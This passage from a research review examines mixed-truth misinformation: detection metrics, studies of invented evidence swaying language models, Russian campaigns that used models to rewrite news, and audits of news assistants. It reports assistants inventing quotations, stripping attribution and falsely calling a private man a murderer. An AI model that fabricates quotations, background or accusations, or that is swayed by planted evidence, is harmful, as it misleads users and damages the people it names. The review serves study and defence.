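DoveScore is the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates events from descriptive facts, such as the number of piers, whose order doesn't matter. It checks each fact against the source, then arranges the confirmed events once in the order of the source and once in the order of the text. The order score is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two lists. The final score is

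α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

where E is the share of events that are correct, O is the order score, D is the share of descriptive facts that are correct, and α is the proportion of all the facts that are events.

If an Alden article has five events and five descriptive facts, all true, but the inspection and the vote are swapped, then α is 0.5, E and D are both 1, and O is 0.9. The score is 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. FactScore would not penalize the swap at all, but a penalty of 0.05 is still small. An honest article would lose 0.1, twice as much, if the system wrongly rejected one of its descriptive facts. The small penalty for swaps probably helps explain why DoveScore fell to 57.9% at the extreme level, behind Qwen3-32B. The formula also doesn't account for meaning, so a harmless swap lowers the score as much as one that shifts the blame.

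DoveScore scores 14.8 points higher than FactScore and more than 8 points higher than the best earlier method that checks a text piece by piece, but only one point higher than GPT-4o mini given the whole text. All the models tested date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores don't show what current models can do. The texts are fiction and television recaps in English, and every system had the correct source in front of it, whereas a journalist who doubts a news story first has to find out the true order of events.

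In a more recent study, Hu and colleagues showed truthful posts to 14 models. For each of 1,090 rumours about six events, they selected and ordered posts to suggest the rumour without presenting it as fact. Twelve of the models accepted the rumour in more than 65% of runs. Acceptance still exceeded 50% when five copies of a model voted, or when another model reviewed their reports along with the posts. Acceptance depended heavily on how the posts were arranged. For the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, it was 77.0% with the full procedure and 26.8% when a single model put the posts together in one attempt.

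Not every acceptance was a clear mistake. One rumour was that a Germanwings airliner had disappeared from radar at 9.39. The posts reported that the radar signal was lost and gave a timestamp of 9.39, so the conclusion seems reasonable. The label "rumour" also comes from an existing dataset and doesn't by itself mean that a claim was false.

Hu and colleagues then tried a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the conclusion and warns the model if none does. It raised the accuracy of the models' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. This check works best for simple claims, such as a count or a name, but it could wrongly cast doubt on a sound conclusion that takes two posts to establish.

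### Facts left out

Models also rearrange facts when nobody asks them to mislead. For *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, with three facts in favour and three against. Models summarised the facts once neutrally and once for an institution with a stake in the decision. In the second summary, they tended to put the favourable facts earlier and use kinder language, such as "just $8,900" for a maximum cost of $8,900.

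The models rarely left anything out. GPT-5.4 showed no shift in which facts it included, and the largest shift among the 12 models and settings was equivalent to about one fact in every ten summaries. But the models had only six facts to fit in. A reporter chooses from hundreds and has to leave most out, so the result may not apply to news.

This also makes omission hard to detect. If an Alden report leaves out the inspection, nothing in the text reveals the gap. Detecting it requires learning about the inspection from another source and then judging that it matters more than the hundreds of other things the report leaves out.

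*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents OmiGraph, a system that checks posts for omissions by comparing them with news from the preceding days. It finds the articles most similar to a post and splits them and the post into segments. For each pair of segments, it uses a language model to assess whether the post leaves something out and what the purpose might be, such as playing down a political motive. OmiGraph then combines these assessments in a network and passes the result to an ordinary misinformation detector.

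The researchers tested OmiGraph on English posts and fact-checked claims, with about a million news articles for comparison, and on Chinese posts, with about 583,000 articles. Adding OmiGraph to a detector built on BERT, an older language model, raised macro-F1 from 71.1% to 75.3% in English and from 78.5% to 84.1% in Chinese. It raised the score of a prompted language model more, from 55.6% to 72.6% in English.

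The test material, though, includes all kinds of misinformation, not just posts that mislead by omission. One post said that Chicago officials adopted a policy of "protecting criminal aliens who prey on their residents". OmiGraph retrieved a news article about the city's plan to sue the Trump administration over a threat to its funding, and flagged the omission of this plan from the post. The plan is useful background, but the post's description of the policy is the more obvious problem.

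Part of the improvement over BERT may come from having a language model analyze the post, rather than from the recovered facts. The researchers also tested a version without any news articles, in which a language model guessed what the post might have omitted. It scored 73.4% or 74.2% in English, depending on the instructions, which preserved more than half of the improvement.

In *Latent Causal Void*, Li, Jian and colleagues (2026) use the missing facts more directly. Their system finds three related articles from the previous seven days. A language model then compares each sentence of the text with each article and writes a short phrase stating a fact that the article contains and the sentence lacks, or reports that nothing is missing. In one case, a text presented a mayor's speech as the cause of street protests. The articles described a budget crisis, stalled talks with unions and a later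 provisional agreement, and the system changed its verdict from real to fake when given these facts.

This system reached a macro-F1 of 78.6% in English and 88.7% in Chinese, ahead of OmiGraph by 2.56 and 2.84 points. When the researchers kept the links to the articles but removed the phrases, the English score fell by about 3 points, which suggests the content of the missing facts helps. Removing the articles altogether lowered the score by about 4.4 points.

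The comparison with OmiGraph is weaker than it looks, because Li and colleagues copied its scores from the earlier publication instead of running it themselves. Their reported English accuracy of 80.8% is also inconsistent with their F1 scores, which imply about 78.7%. The English texts average only 1.4 sentences, so they resemble posts more than articles, and posts that short leave out almost everything whether or not they mislead anyone.

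### Headlines that mislead about their own articles

A news preview on social media, made up of a headline and a picture, is an easier case because the missing context is in the linked article. Many readers never open that article. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that people share more than 75% of links without clicking on them. It describes a preview that suggests an organised crackdown on lawbreakers, while the full article is about public concern that aggressive operations were affecting ordinary immigrants.

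The researchers built a benchmark of 6,000 factually correct previews, half of them misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 labeled each preview independently. Each model described what a reader would understand from the headline and picture, then what a reader of the whole article would understand, and judged whether the difference was substantial. The researchers kept only the previews that both models labeled the same way. Human judges agreed with the labels in more than 94% of cases. Requiring the models to agree removes borderline previews, so an editor who has to judge every headline would face a harder task than the models did.

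The models compared each preview with its full article. For recall and the false positive rate, misleading previews count as fake items and fair ones as real.

| Model | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with reasoning | 71% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% |
| OMGuard | 88% | 16% |

The researchers trained OMGuard, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, to explain the gap between the two readings. Its overall accuracy is 86%, the same as the far larger Qwen3-VL-235B. It catches more misleading previews than the larger model but flags four times as many fair ones. That might be acceptable for a newsroom that wants a warning before publication, but probably not for a platform that publicly labels other people's headlines.

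The most common fault was missing background or conditions, which accounted for 67% of the misleading previews. Adding a few words can often fix this. The researchers asked models to rewrite the headlines with at most three extra words. When both models could change the wording freely, OMGuard found and corrected 75% of the misleading previews without help, compared with 56% for Qwen3-VL-235B. The success rate fell to 17% when a model was told only that a headline was misleading, without an explanation of the fault.

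In some previews, the picture caused the false impression. Rewriting the headline fixed 88% of the previews where the text caused it, but only 46% of those where the picture did. The researchers took 20 previews that no headline could fix and replaced the pictures with generated images that matched the article better, which fixed 90% of them. They don't recommend generated images for real news, and suggest that editors instead choose a more representative photograph from the archive.

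## Contextual fabrication: invented background for a true claim

A writer who had only the true facts of the Alden closure could build this contextual fabrication around them:

> On 4 March the Alden town council voted 7 to 2 to close the Mill Road bridge, after an inspection found corrosion in two of its twelve piers. Helen Marsh, the council's senior bridge engineer, had warned about the piers in October. The council dismissed her three weeks later. "They told me to stop putting it in writing," Marsh said. A former colleague, who wanted to remain anonymous, confirmed her account. The Northern Institute for Bridge Safety had already placed Mill Road among the region's ten most dangerous crossings.

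The first sentence is true, but the rest is invented, including an expert, a quotation, an organisation, earlier events and a timeline. The timeline makes the dismissal look like punishment by placing it three weeks after a warning. A gap of two years would not have that effect. The quotation supplies a motive. The institute appears to have no connection with Marsh, so the accusation no longer depends on the word of one aggrieved employee.

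An article in MANYFAKE shows how specific such inventions can be. It describes a half-time performance by the Three Stooges, an American comedy act, at the first Super Bowl in 1967. The date of the game and the marching bands are real, but the performance never happened, so this isn't contextual fabrication in the strict sense. To support the claim, the model invented a "National Archive of Live Entertainment", with a founding year of 1992, and a preservation network that supposedly holds the footage.

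A true central claim can make invented background more believable in two ways. First, as with a changed detail, a reader who confirms the vote may then trust the rest. Second, the invented background seems to explain the true claim. Marsh's invented warning about the piers is followed by a real inspection that found corrosion in them, so the inspection appears to prove her right, although it would have found the same corrosion if she had never been invented.

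### Which details a checker can refute

A checker can refute an invented detail if it would have left a trace in a reasonably complete record, had it been true. Otherwise the checker can only report finding no evidence for it.

| Invented detail | Where a checker would look | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh's job | Council staff lists, a professional register | Refuted, if the records are complete |
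| Her warning in October | Internal council files | Unconfirmed, unless the council opens them |
| Her dismissal | Confidential personnel files | Unconfirmed, unless her job is refuted |
| Her quotation | Marsh herself | Unconfirmed, unless her job is refuted |
| The anonymous colleague | Nowhere | Unconfirmed |
| The institute | Company and charity registers | Probably refuted, though an informal group might not register |
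| Its list of dangerous bridges | The institute's publications | Unconfirmed, if the list could be private |

Some simple arithmetic shows why the completeness of a record matters. Suppose a checker starts out thinking it equally likely that Marsh exists and that she doesn't. If a professional register lists 99% of engineers in such jobs and Marsh isn't on it, the chance that she exists falls to

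0.5 × 0.01 ÷ (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 1%

But if a web search would find only 40% of real council engineers, an unsuccessful search lowers the chance only to

0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 37.5%

A denial from the council would be weak evidence, since a council that had dismissed a whistleblower might also deny it. Proving that Marsh never worked there would disprove the dismissal and the quotation, but the institute and its list would need a separate check.

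The researchers ran into this problem when they reviewed 480 first versions of MANYFAKE articles. They could consult outside fact-checking sources but couldn't establish whether 18 of the stories were true or false.

### The effect of detail on readers

Added detail can make a claim more believable, but the effect was very small in the one experiment that tested this with COVID-19 statements. *Narrative elaboration makes misinformation and corrective information regarding COVID-19 more believable* (Greer, Fitzgerald and Vijaykumar, 2022) describes how 80 people rated true and false statements from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree). Some statements, such as "Garlic can cure COVID-19", appeared alone, while others came with an explanation, in this case that garlic is a healthy food that may have antimicrobial properties.

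The average total score for false statements was 26.66 without an explanation and 27.86 with one. The standardised difference, Cohen's d, was 0.15. It is calculated by dividing the gap between the averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the group with explanations would be higher than one from the other group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. If each total is the sum of ten ratings, as the size of the questionnaire suggests, the average rating was about an eighth of a point higher with explanations on the seven-point scale.

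Ratings of true statements rose about as much, from 45.01 to 46.71, so the gap between true and false statements didn't shrink. People who read the explanations still rated the true statements far higher. The explanations also didn't change how willing people were to share the false statements.

Greer and colleagues describe their work as a pilot study with a small sample, and 66 of the 80 participants were under 35. Their garlic example is also a false claim with a partly true explanation, whereas contextual fabrication adds false background to a true claim, such as the Alden closure. The garlic explanation is only one sentence, not a story with characters and a plot.

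Memory research offers a closer comparison between inventing a detail and changing one. In *Evaluating Suggestibility to Additive and Contradictory Misinformation Following Explicit Error Detection* (Huff and Umanath, 2018), people read a fictional story and then answered questions containing misleading details. Some details contradicted the story, as the ten corroded piers contradict the inspection report. Others added to it, as the detail about Marsh adds to the account of the Alden vote. On a later test, people accepted more of the added details than the contradictory ones. Warnings and instructions to look for errors didn't reduce acceptance of the added details, even when participants had seen examples of both kinds.

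Umanath, Ries and Huff (2019), in *Reducing Suggestibility to Additive Versus Contradictory Misinformation in Younger and Older Adults*, found that people accepted more added details than contradictory ones, even though they detected both equally well. In *Evaluating The Efficacy Of Detection Instructions On Additive And Contradictory Misinformation* (Mazela and Huff, 2026), participants watched videos of household scenes. Instructions to look for misinformation reduced the influence of both kinds, particularly among older adults.

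All three studies tested memory of material participants had already read or watched. Most people who read about Alden will never have seen the inspection report, so a claim of ten corroded piers won't contradict anything they know. An added detail may then have no advantage over a changed one.

### More detail, more to check

Each invention also gives a checker another chance to expose the story. If an article has five invented details and a checker has a 30% chance of refuting each, the chance of refuting at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. This assumes that the chances are independent, which they often aren't. It also assumes that every detail can be refuted, but if the five details were anonymous colleagues, a checker would have almost nothing to check.

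MANYFAKE provides some evidence for this second effect. When Wang and colleagues compared the four optimisation steps, Gemini 3 Flash detected articles with added invented authorities or background more often than articles with added true statements or a more journalistic style. The pattern was very similar for GPT-5.1, the second-best detector. The results for the three kinds of fact distortion also fit this pattern, as Gemini 3 Flash caught 70% to 78% of the contextual fabrications but at most 66% of the other two kinds.

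Wang and colleagues suggest that references to invented authorities introduce claims that a detector can check and find false. True statements make detection harder because they raise the share of the article that is accurate and make the whole article more plausible. A journalistic style weakens detectors that rely on wording.

The first part of this explanation needs some qualification, because the detectors received only the title and text of each article and couldn't look up an institute in a register. They could judge an institute only by what they had learned in training or by whether its name sounded invented. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the additions, and a more capable one might have invented more convincing institutions. The benchmark also contains no real articles, so the results can't show whether the detectors would treat a real but obscure bridge institute as equally suspect.

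Results from the 2024 Penn State competition were less consistent. Wang and colleagues recorded how often people and models recognised the fake stories, grouped by how the entrants had refined them. The number of stories in each group can be calculated from the percentages.

| Refinement | Stories | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authorities | 41 | 63% | 63% | 66% |
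| Added examples and detail | 11 | 64% | 27% | 64% |
| Adjusted style | 48 | 65% | 58% | 71% |
| Added true facts | 5 at most | 50% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o did badly on stories with added detail, the opposite of what MANYFAKE would suggest, but its 27% is only three stories out of eleven. The zeros for added true facts agree with MANYFAKE but are based on even fewer stories. People did about equally well against the first three refinements. Entrants often combined several methods in one story, so it is hard to attribute the result to any one of them.

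### How language models respond to invented evidence

A detector that recognises a fake institute has an advantage over one that accepts the institute's findings. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much invented evidence changes a model's judgement. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used real news articles from eight subject areas to write 4,800 false claims at three levels of difficulty. Easy claims openly contradicted known facts, medium ones mixed accurate context with invented details, and hard ones subtly distorted the original. GPT-4.1 then invented supporting evidence that was hard to disprove, such as expert statements, personal accounts and supposed leaks, and revised it over several rounds. Other models rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

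The average scores for the hard claims were as follows.

| Model | Claim alone | With first-draft evidence | With evidence after three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

First-draft evidence hardly changed the scores, and it made GPT-5 more sceptical. The revised evidence moved every model from disbelief to some degree of belief. Scores rose by an average of 93.0% across all models and by 119.6% for GPT-5. A single piece of revised evidence raised GPT-5's score by 85.4%.

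The percentages make the shift look more precise than it is, because they depend on the scale starting at 1. If the same five answers were numbered from 0 to 4, GPT-5's doubling on the hard claims would become a threefold rise. Put more plainly, GPT-5 moved about two steps out of a possible four.

Some of the movement is also reasonable, because the models had to judge a claim together with its evidence and couldn't look anything up. A person who read several apparently credible reports would probably believe the claim more too, and human experts rated 89.5% of the invented evidence as credible. Reasoning seems to have made Qwen-turbo more susceptible, since its scores with the evidence were 23.1% higher when it reasoned first. Wan and colleagues suggest that such models build on the premises they receive and favour a coherent argument over facts learned in training.

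The invented evidence also changed the models' advice. The researchers asked the models 800 questions, such as whether the user needed a vaccination, with and without the evidence. It changed 29% of GPT-5's suggestions and 37.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's, and often replaced cautious advice with riskier advice.

As a remedy, the researchers had another model read the evidence first and write a warning about its apparent purpose, for instance that it cited facts selectively. Warnings by GPT-4.1 lowered belief by 31.8% on average, and those by Qwen2.5-72B by 11.0%. GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, which may have helped it recognise the pattern. The tests included only false claims. Such warnings might also make a model doubt honest reports, since genuine evidence supports the claim it accompanies too.

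A larger test comes closer to isolating the effect of a false background. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents MisBench, which is built from 431,113 factual claims, most of them from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It contains 10,346,712 texts, 24 for each claim, 18 of them false. One type of false text changes a fact but describes its subject correctly. Another changes the fact and also adds a made-up description of the subject to fit it. In the Alden example, a text of the first type might place the Mill Road bridge over a railway instead of a river, and one of the second type would also describe it as an old railway footbridge.

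The researchers asked twelve models whether each text was misinformation. For single facts that a model did not already know, ten of the twelve detected fewer falsehoods when the description was also invented. The results for five of the models follow.

| Model | Correct description | Invented description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.7% | 52.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60.3% | 56.3% |
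| Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 35.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 31.8% | 19.4% |

These figures measure recall on false texts only, so they partly reflect how readily a model answers "yes". Qwen2.5-3B, a far smaller model than Qwen2.5-72B, caught 67.3% of the false facts with a correct description. The drop from one column to the next is more informative because it compares each model with itself. It suggests that a fitting background usually makes a falsehood harder to detect, at least when the model doesn't know the fact.

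Models did better on claims that combined several linked facts. When Llama 3 8B could already give the correct answer, for example, it detected an average of 31% of these claims, against 23% of single-fact claims. Peng and colleagues think that more facts give a model more chances to find an error. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about invented authorities.

When models were asked questions they could answer correctly on their own, they kept the correct answer less than 20% of the time after reading one false text. They did much better when they also had a correct text to compare it with.

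Peng and colleagues turned this into a detection method. The model identifies the main subject of a text, retrieves the subject's Wikipedia description, writes its own account and compares that account with the text. On texts with an invented description, the method raised recall from 43% to 71% for Gemma 2 9B and from 12% to 79% for Llama 3 8B. Giving Llama the Wikipedia description without the other steps raised its recall only to 23%. The method depends on the subject having a Wikipedia entry, which a real council engineer in Alden would be as unlikely to have as Helen Marsh.

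## Where mixed-truth text occurs in practice

Researchers created the articles in MANYFAKE and MisBench to test detectors. In the best-documented real campaigns, propagandists have mostly used language models to rewrite existing news with a political slant. They publish the rewritten articles in bulk and mix in a smaller number of made-up stories. Mixed-truth text also arises by accident, when an AI assistant misreports the news in answer to a user's question.

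### DC Weekly

DC Weekly was a website that posed as an American news outlet, with a professional design and fictional journalists. In December 2023 the BBC, working with researchers at Clemson University, revealed that the site belonged to a Russian influence operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023.

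Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles word for word, mainly from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American website, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. It then had an OpenAI model rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could still match many of the rewrites to their originals because the pictures, facts, people and quotations were the same. These rewrites changed the slant rather than the facts, so they fit none of MANYFAKE's three kinds. In a few articles, the model had mistakenly left notes mentioning a cynical tone towards the American government or a preference for Republicans.

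The site also carried more than a dozen wholly false stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten news mainly served as a backdrop for such stories. The site therefore mixed true and false articles more than true and false statements within an article. A reader who looked up a few of DC Weekly's other stories would have found news outlets reporting the same events.

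The language model's clearest effect was on volume. The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the change. Wack and colleagues deliberately left out the two quieter months just before the switch. Including them would have made the increase look larger. The researchers can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as hiring more people.

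The evidence that the site also covered a wider range of topics is weaker. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is low when an article sticks to one topic and high when it spreads over many. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55% that they describe as almost double. They calculated entropy for each article before averaging, so a site with half its articles purely about crime and half purely about war would score zero despite covering two topics. The increase could therefore mean that individual articles became less focused, without the site as a whole covering more topics.

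To measure persuasion, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main argument. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The operators had more than doubled their output without a measurable loss of persuasiveness. But both sets were propaganda and neither was wholly false, so the survey can't show whether mixing in true facts makes a story more convincing.

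### The CopyCop network

The operation continued after DC Weekly was exposed. The security company Recorded Future calls a network of similar websites CopyCop, and believes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from Russian military intelligence. In its first report on the network, Recorded Future (2024) noted that Dougan, the reported owner of DC Weekly, had denied that his sites were part of a Russian influence operation.

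Recorded Future (2024) later counted more than 1,000 invented journalist profiles on 120 new sites. In 2025 the network added over 300 sites, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*. Most of these seem to have been filler. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, 29 had only republished news from elsewhere by the time of the report. The other six had carried the network's own stories or been mentioned on social media.

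Some of those stories are contextual fabrications. In September 2024 the United States gave Moldova an aid package for its energy infrastructure. An article on a CopyCop site later claimed that the mayor of the capital, Ion Ceban, had accused President Maia Sandu of embezzling the money. The article included an invented quotation from Ceban and appeared under the name of a real Romanian journalist. Recorded Future does not say whether a language model wrote the article.

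The evidence of a model's involvement is better for a story from June 2025. Shortly after Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with drones, a CopyCop site called Silver City News reported that leaked NATO intelligence showed Russia preparing a huge retaliation against Ukrainian cities. The drone attack was real, but Recorded Future treats the leak as part of an attempt to make Russia look strong. The article ended with a note from the model about how it had rewritten the text. The note suggests that the model was given the story and only reworded it, so a person may have invented the leak.

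Minor misrepresentation needs even less help from a model. Abu-Fadel (2026) recounts in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that accounts aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine when Russia shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery in June 2026. They only had to change the name of the attacker and could keep the place, the date and the damage the same.

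### What the French articles contain

The most detailed study of CopyCop's writing, *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026), compares 2,646 articles from 84 of its French sites with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from a French newspaper group. It found remnants of instructions or other signs of a language model on 50 of the 84 sites. One article still contained the model's checklist of how it had followed its instructions, and most of those instructions concerned political slant and the removal of references to other media.

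A slant can turn into a new claim, as in one story about thefts of expensive bicycles. It says that President Macron's government ignored the thefts, "thereby exacerbating an already critical economic situation". This links a crime report to a complaint about the national economy, much as fact mismatch does, but states the link openly. A fact-checker could confirm the thefts but would struggle to prove or disprove that the government ignored them.

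About 11% of sentences in the propaganda articles contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the newspapers. The propaganda articles were also more negative, particularly towards the end, and recycled more text. Nearly 10% shared over half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles.

The scarcity of quotations is a little surprising, because a writer who fabricates context can easily make up an expert, as in the example of Helen Marsh in Alden. But it is consistent with a rewriting process that replaces the original sources with assertions. Icard and colleagues did not test whether the rewrites kept to the people and organisations in the originals, or count false statements. Their results describe the style and origin of the articles, but not how many contain a minor misrepresentation or an invented background.

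### How far the campaigns reach

Recorded Future measures CopyCop's reach with the Breakout Scale, a six-category scale published by the Brookings Institution. Content in the lowest category stays within one community on one platform. Content in categories three and four spreads on several platforms and then into other media, and category five requires a celebrity or other prominent figure to amplify it. Recorded Future says CopyCop's stories routinely reach categories three and four and have reached category five.

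The scale records where a story spreads, so a story can score highly without changing anyone's mind. The scores also apply to the network's most successful stories, many of which involved faked videos or staged interviews with supposed whistleblowers. They reveal little about the audience for the thousands of rewritten articles, which may have had hardly any readers.

AI companies also report on operations that misuse their services. OpenAI disrupted four China-linked operations between March and June 2025, according to The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025). These operations combined influence campaigns with surveillance and attempts to trick individuals, so the number is not a count of misleading texts. A company can see only what happens on its own service. Recorded Future found that CopyCop very likely runs modified versions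 of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers, where no AI company can observe it.

Some campaigns deceive readers mainly about where the content comes from. In August 2025, the security company Graphika identified 11 websites that published AI-written summaries and translations of reports from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, as if they were original journalism. Domino Theory's *France identifies network of fake news sites managed by Chinese state media* reports that a French government agency later identified 13 such sites. A summary on these sites could mislead readers about its source even if it were entirely faithful to the original.

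### Opinions that become facts

Language models also distort true material when users want an accurate answer. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested this with a task a reporter might face. They gathered 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM (a Google tool that cites passages from uploaded documents) five questions. They gave each tool 10, 100 or 300 documents, but ChatGPT could not take 300.

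Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination, a plausible statement that the documents do not support. Hallucinations appeared in two of NotebookLM's 15 answers and in ten of the 25 answers from the other two tools.

The models seldom got names or numbers wrong. More often they removed the attribution from an opinion, so that a senator's view of the dangers of TikTok, given at a hearing, was presented as fact. In Alden, the same error would turn "a residents' group said the bridge was unsafe" into "the bridge was unsafe". This is an unintended minor misrepresentation of a source or of certainty.

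In a more serious error, ChatGPT described the proposed ban as a response in kind to Chinese policy, a motive absent from the document it cited. Hagar and colleagues classed 14% of the hallucinations as this serious. One person judged all the answers, which concerned a single topic, so the study is better evidence of the types of error than of their frequency.

### The EBU and BBC test

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger test with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers to a common set of 30 questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers.

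| Type of significant problem | Share of answers | Range across broadcasters |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or unsupportive sources | 31% | 14–51% |
| Inaccuracy, including in quotations | 20% | 8–40% |
| Insufficient context | 14% | 4–24% |
| Inaccurate quotations (answers with quotations only) | 12% | 2–25% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1–17% |
| Added opinion that seems to come from the broadcaster | 6% | 2–15% |
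| Any of these | 45% | 26–67% |

The examples include all three kinds of fact distortion, though the categories don't correspond to them. ChatGPT said that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events "analyzed" in 2024. Researchers had recorded 219 events but had investigated only 29 in detail. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, so the wrong total reduced the share from 86% to 11%.

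Copilot's answer about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute contained a fact mismatch. It implied that he resigned as an adviser to President Trump because of the controversy. The controversy and the resignation both happened, but the causal link was false. ChatGPT made a similar error about Peter Sullivan, a British man who spent more than 38 years in prison before a court overturned his murder conviction. It said that the police reopened the case after his exoneration, which made them look slower than they were. They had begun the new investigation while his appeal was still under way.

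When a BBC journalist asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity added invented background to a real event. It gave quotations from the city council and a trade union that were not in the articles it cited and seem to be made up. It also reworded a genuine quotation from the union's leader. Official quotations like these make a report look well researched.

Several features of the test affect the figures. Gemini accounted for most of the sourcing problems, which affected 72% of its answers and 15% to 24% of the other assistants' answers. The questions included a request, rare among ordinary users, to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. The journalists were also judging how AI companies treat their employers' work, while those employers were calling for tighter rules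 on the companies. Differences in how strictly the journalists judged answers probably explain part of the wide range in results between broadcasters.

The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC test, which used answers from December 2024. The share of BBC answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%. The first test used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so the real improvement may have been larger.

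### Tests since 2025

There seems to be no 2026 repeat of the EBU test. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The models tested are now well out of date. Two newer tests had more favourable results, though neither measured the same thing as the EBU test.

In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv monastery. A chatbot can reject the false assumption in this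 question if it finds news reports of the attack, but that does not test whether it would summarize those reports accurately in every detail.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that many answers were accurate and that no model repeated the main falsehoods on the more sensitive topics. The remaining errors look more like fact distortion. Some models presented outdated information as current, and others presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A user who looked up such a rule would find that it exists but might not notice that it applies only in Scotland, for example.

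### A real person and an invented crime

An error about a private individual can do much more damage than one about a public policy. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed a complaint against OpenAI with the Norwegian data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it had described him as a man convicted of murdering two of his sons. No such crime had taken place, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

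This reverses the usual pattern of contextual fabrication, because the central claim is false and the background is partly true. A neighbour who read about a murderer called Arve Hjalmar Holmen might assume that he was someone else with the same name, but not if the details about his town and children matched.

The complaint relies on the European requirement that personal data be accurate. In noyb's view, a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not meet that requirement. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web for information about people and had stopped making the accusation.

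### How common mixed-truth text is

Nobody seems to have measured how much online misinformation is both mixed-truth and written by AI. Doing so would require a representative sample of online text, a check of the individual statements in each item, and a reliable way to tell whether AI wrote the item.

Existing collections meet only some of these conditions. Yi's collection covers only messages that fact-checkers chose to examine, and it doesn't show who or what wrote them. Icard and colleagues have good evidence that a model wrote their French articles, but they did not check the facts. They cite research by Hanley and Durumeric that found a sharp rise in machine-written news after the release of ChatGPT, especially on unreliable sites. That research measures how much news is machine-written, which doesn't show how much of it is false.

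The known campaigns may also be unusually careless. Both DC Weekly and CopyCop published articles that still contained notes from their models, which helped researchers establish how the campaigns worked. Even in the French collection, only 238 of the 2,646 articles (9%) contained such remnants. If a model wrote all of them, as Icard and colleagues presume, a search for remnants alone would have missed 91% of the articles, and it would miss every article from an operation that proofread its text thoroughly.

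Accidental distortion is no easier to estimate. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, cited by Advanced Television, found that 10% of respondents use AI chatbots for news. Multiplying this by the EBU's 45% would not give the share of people who receive a distorted answer, because the 45% applies to older models and a fixed set of questions, and includes accurate answers that lacked a proper source.

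## Do readers believe mixed-truth text more than wholly false text?

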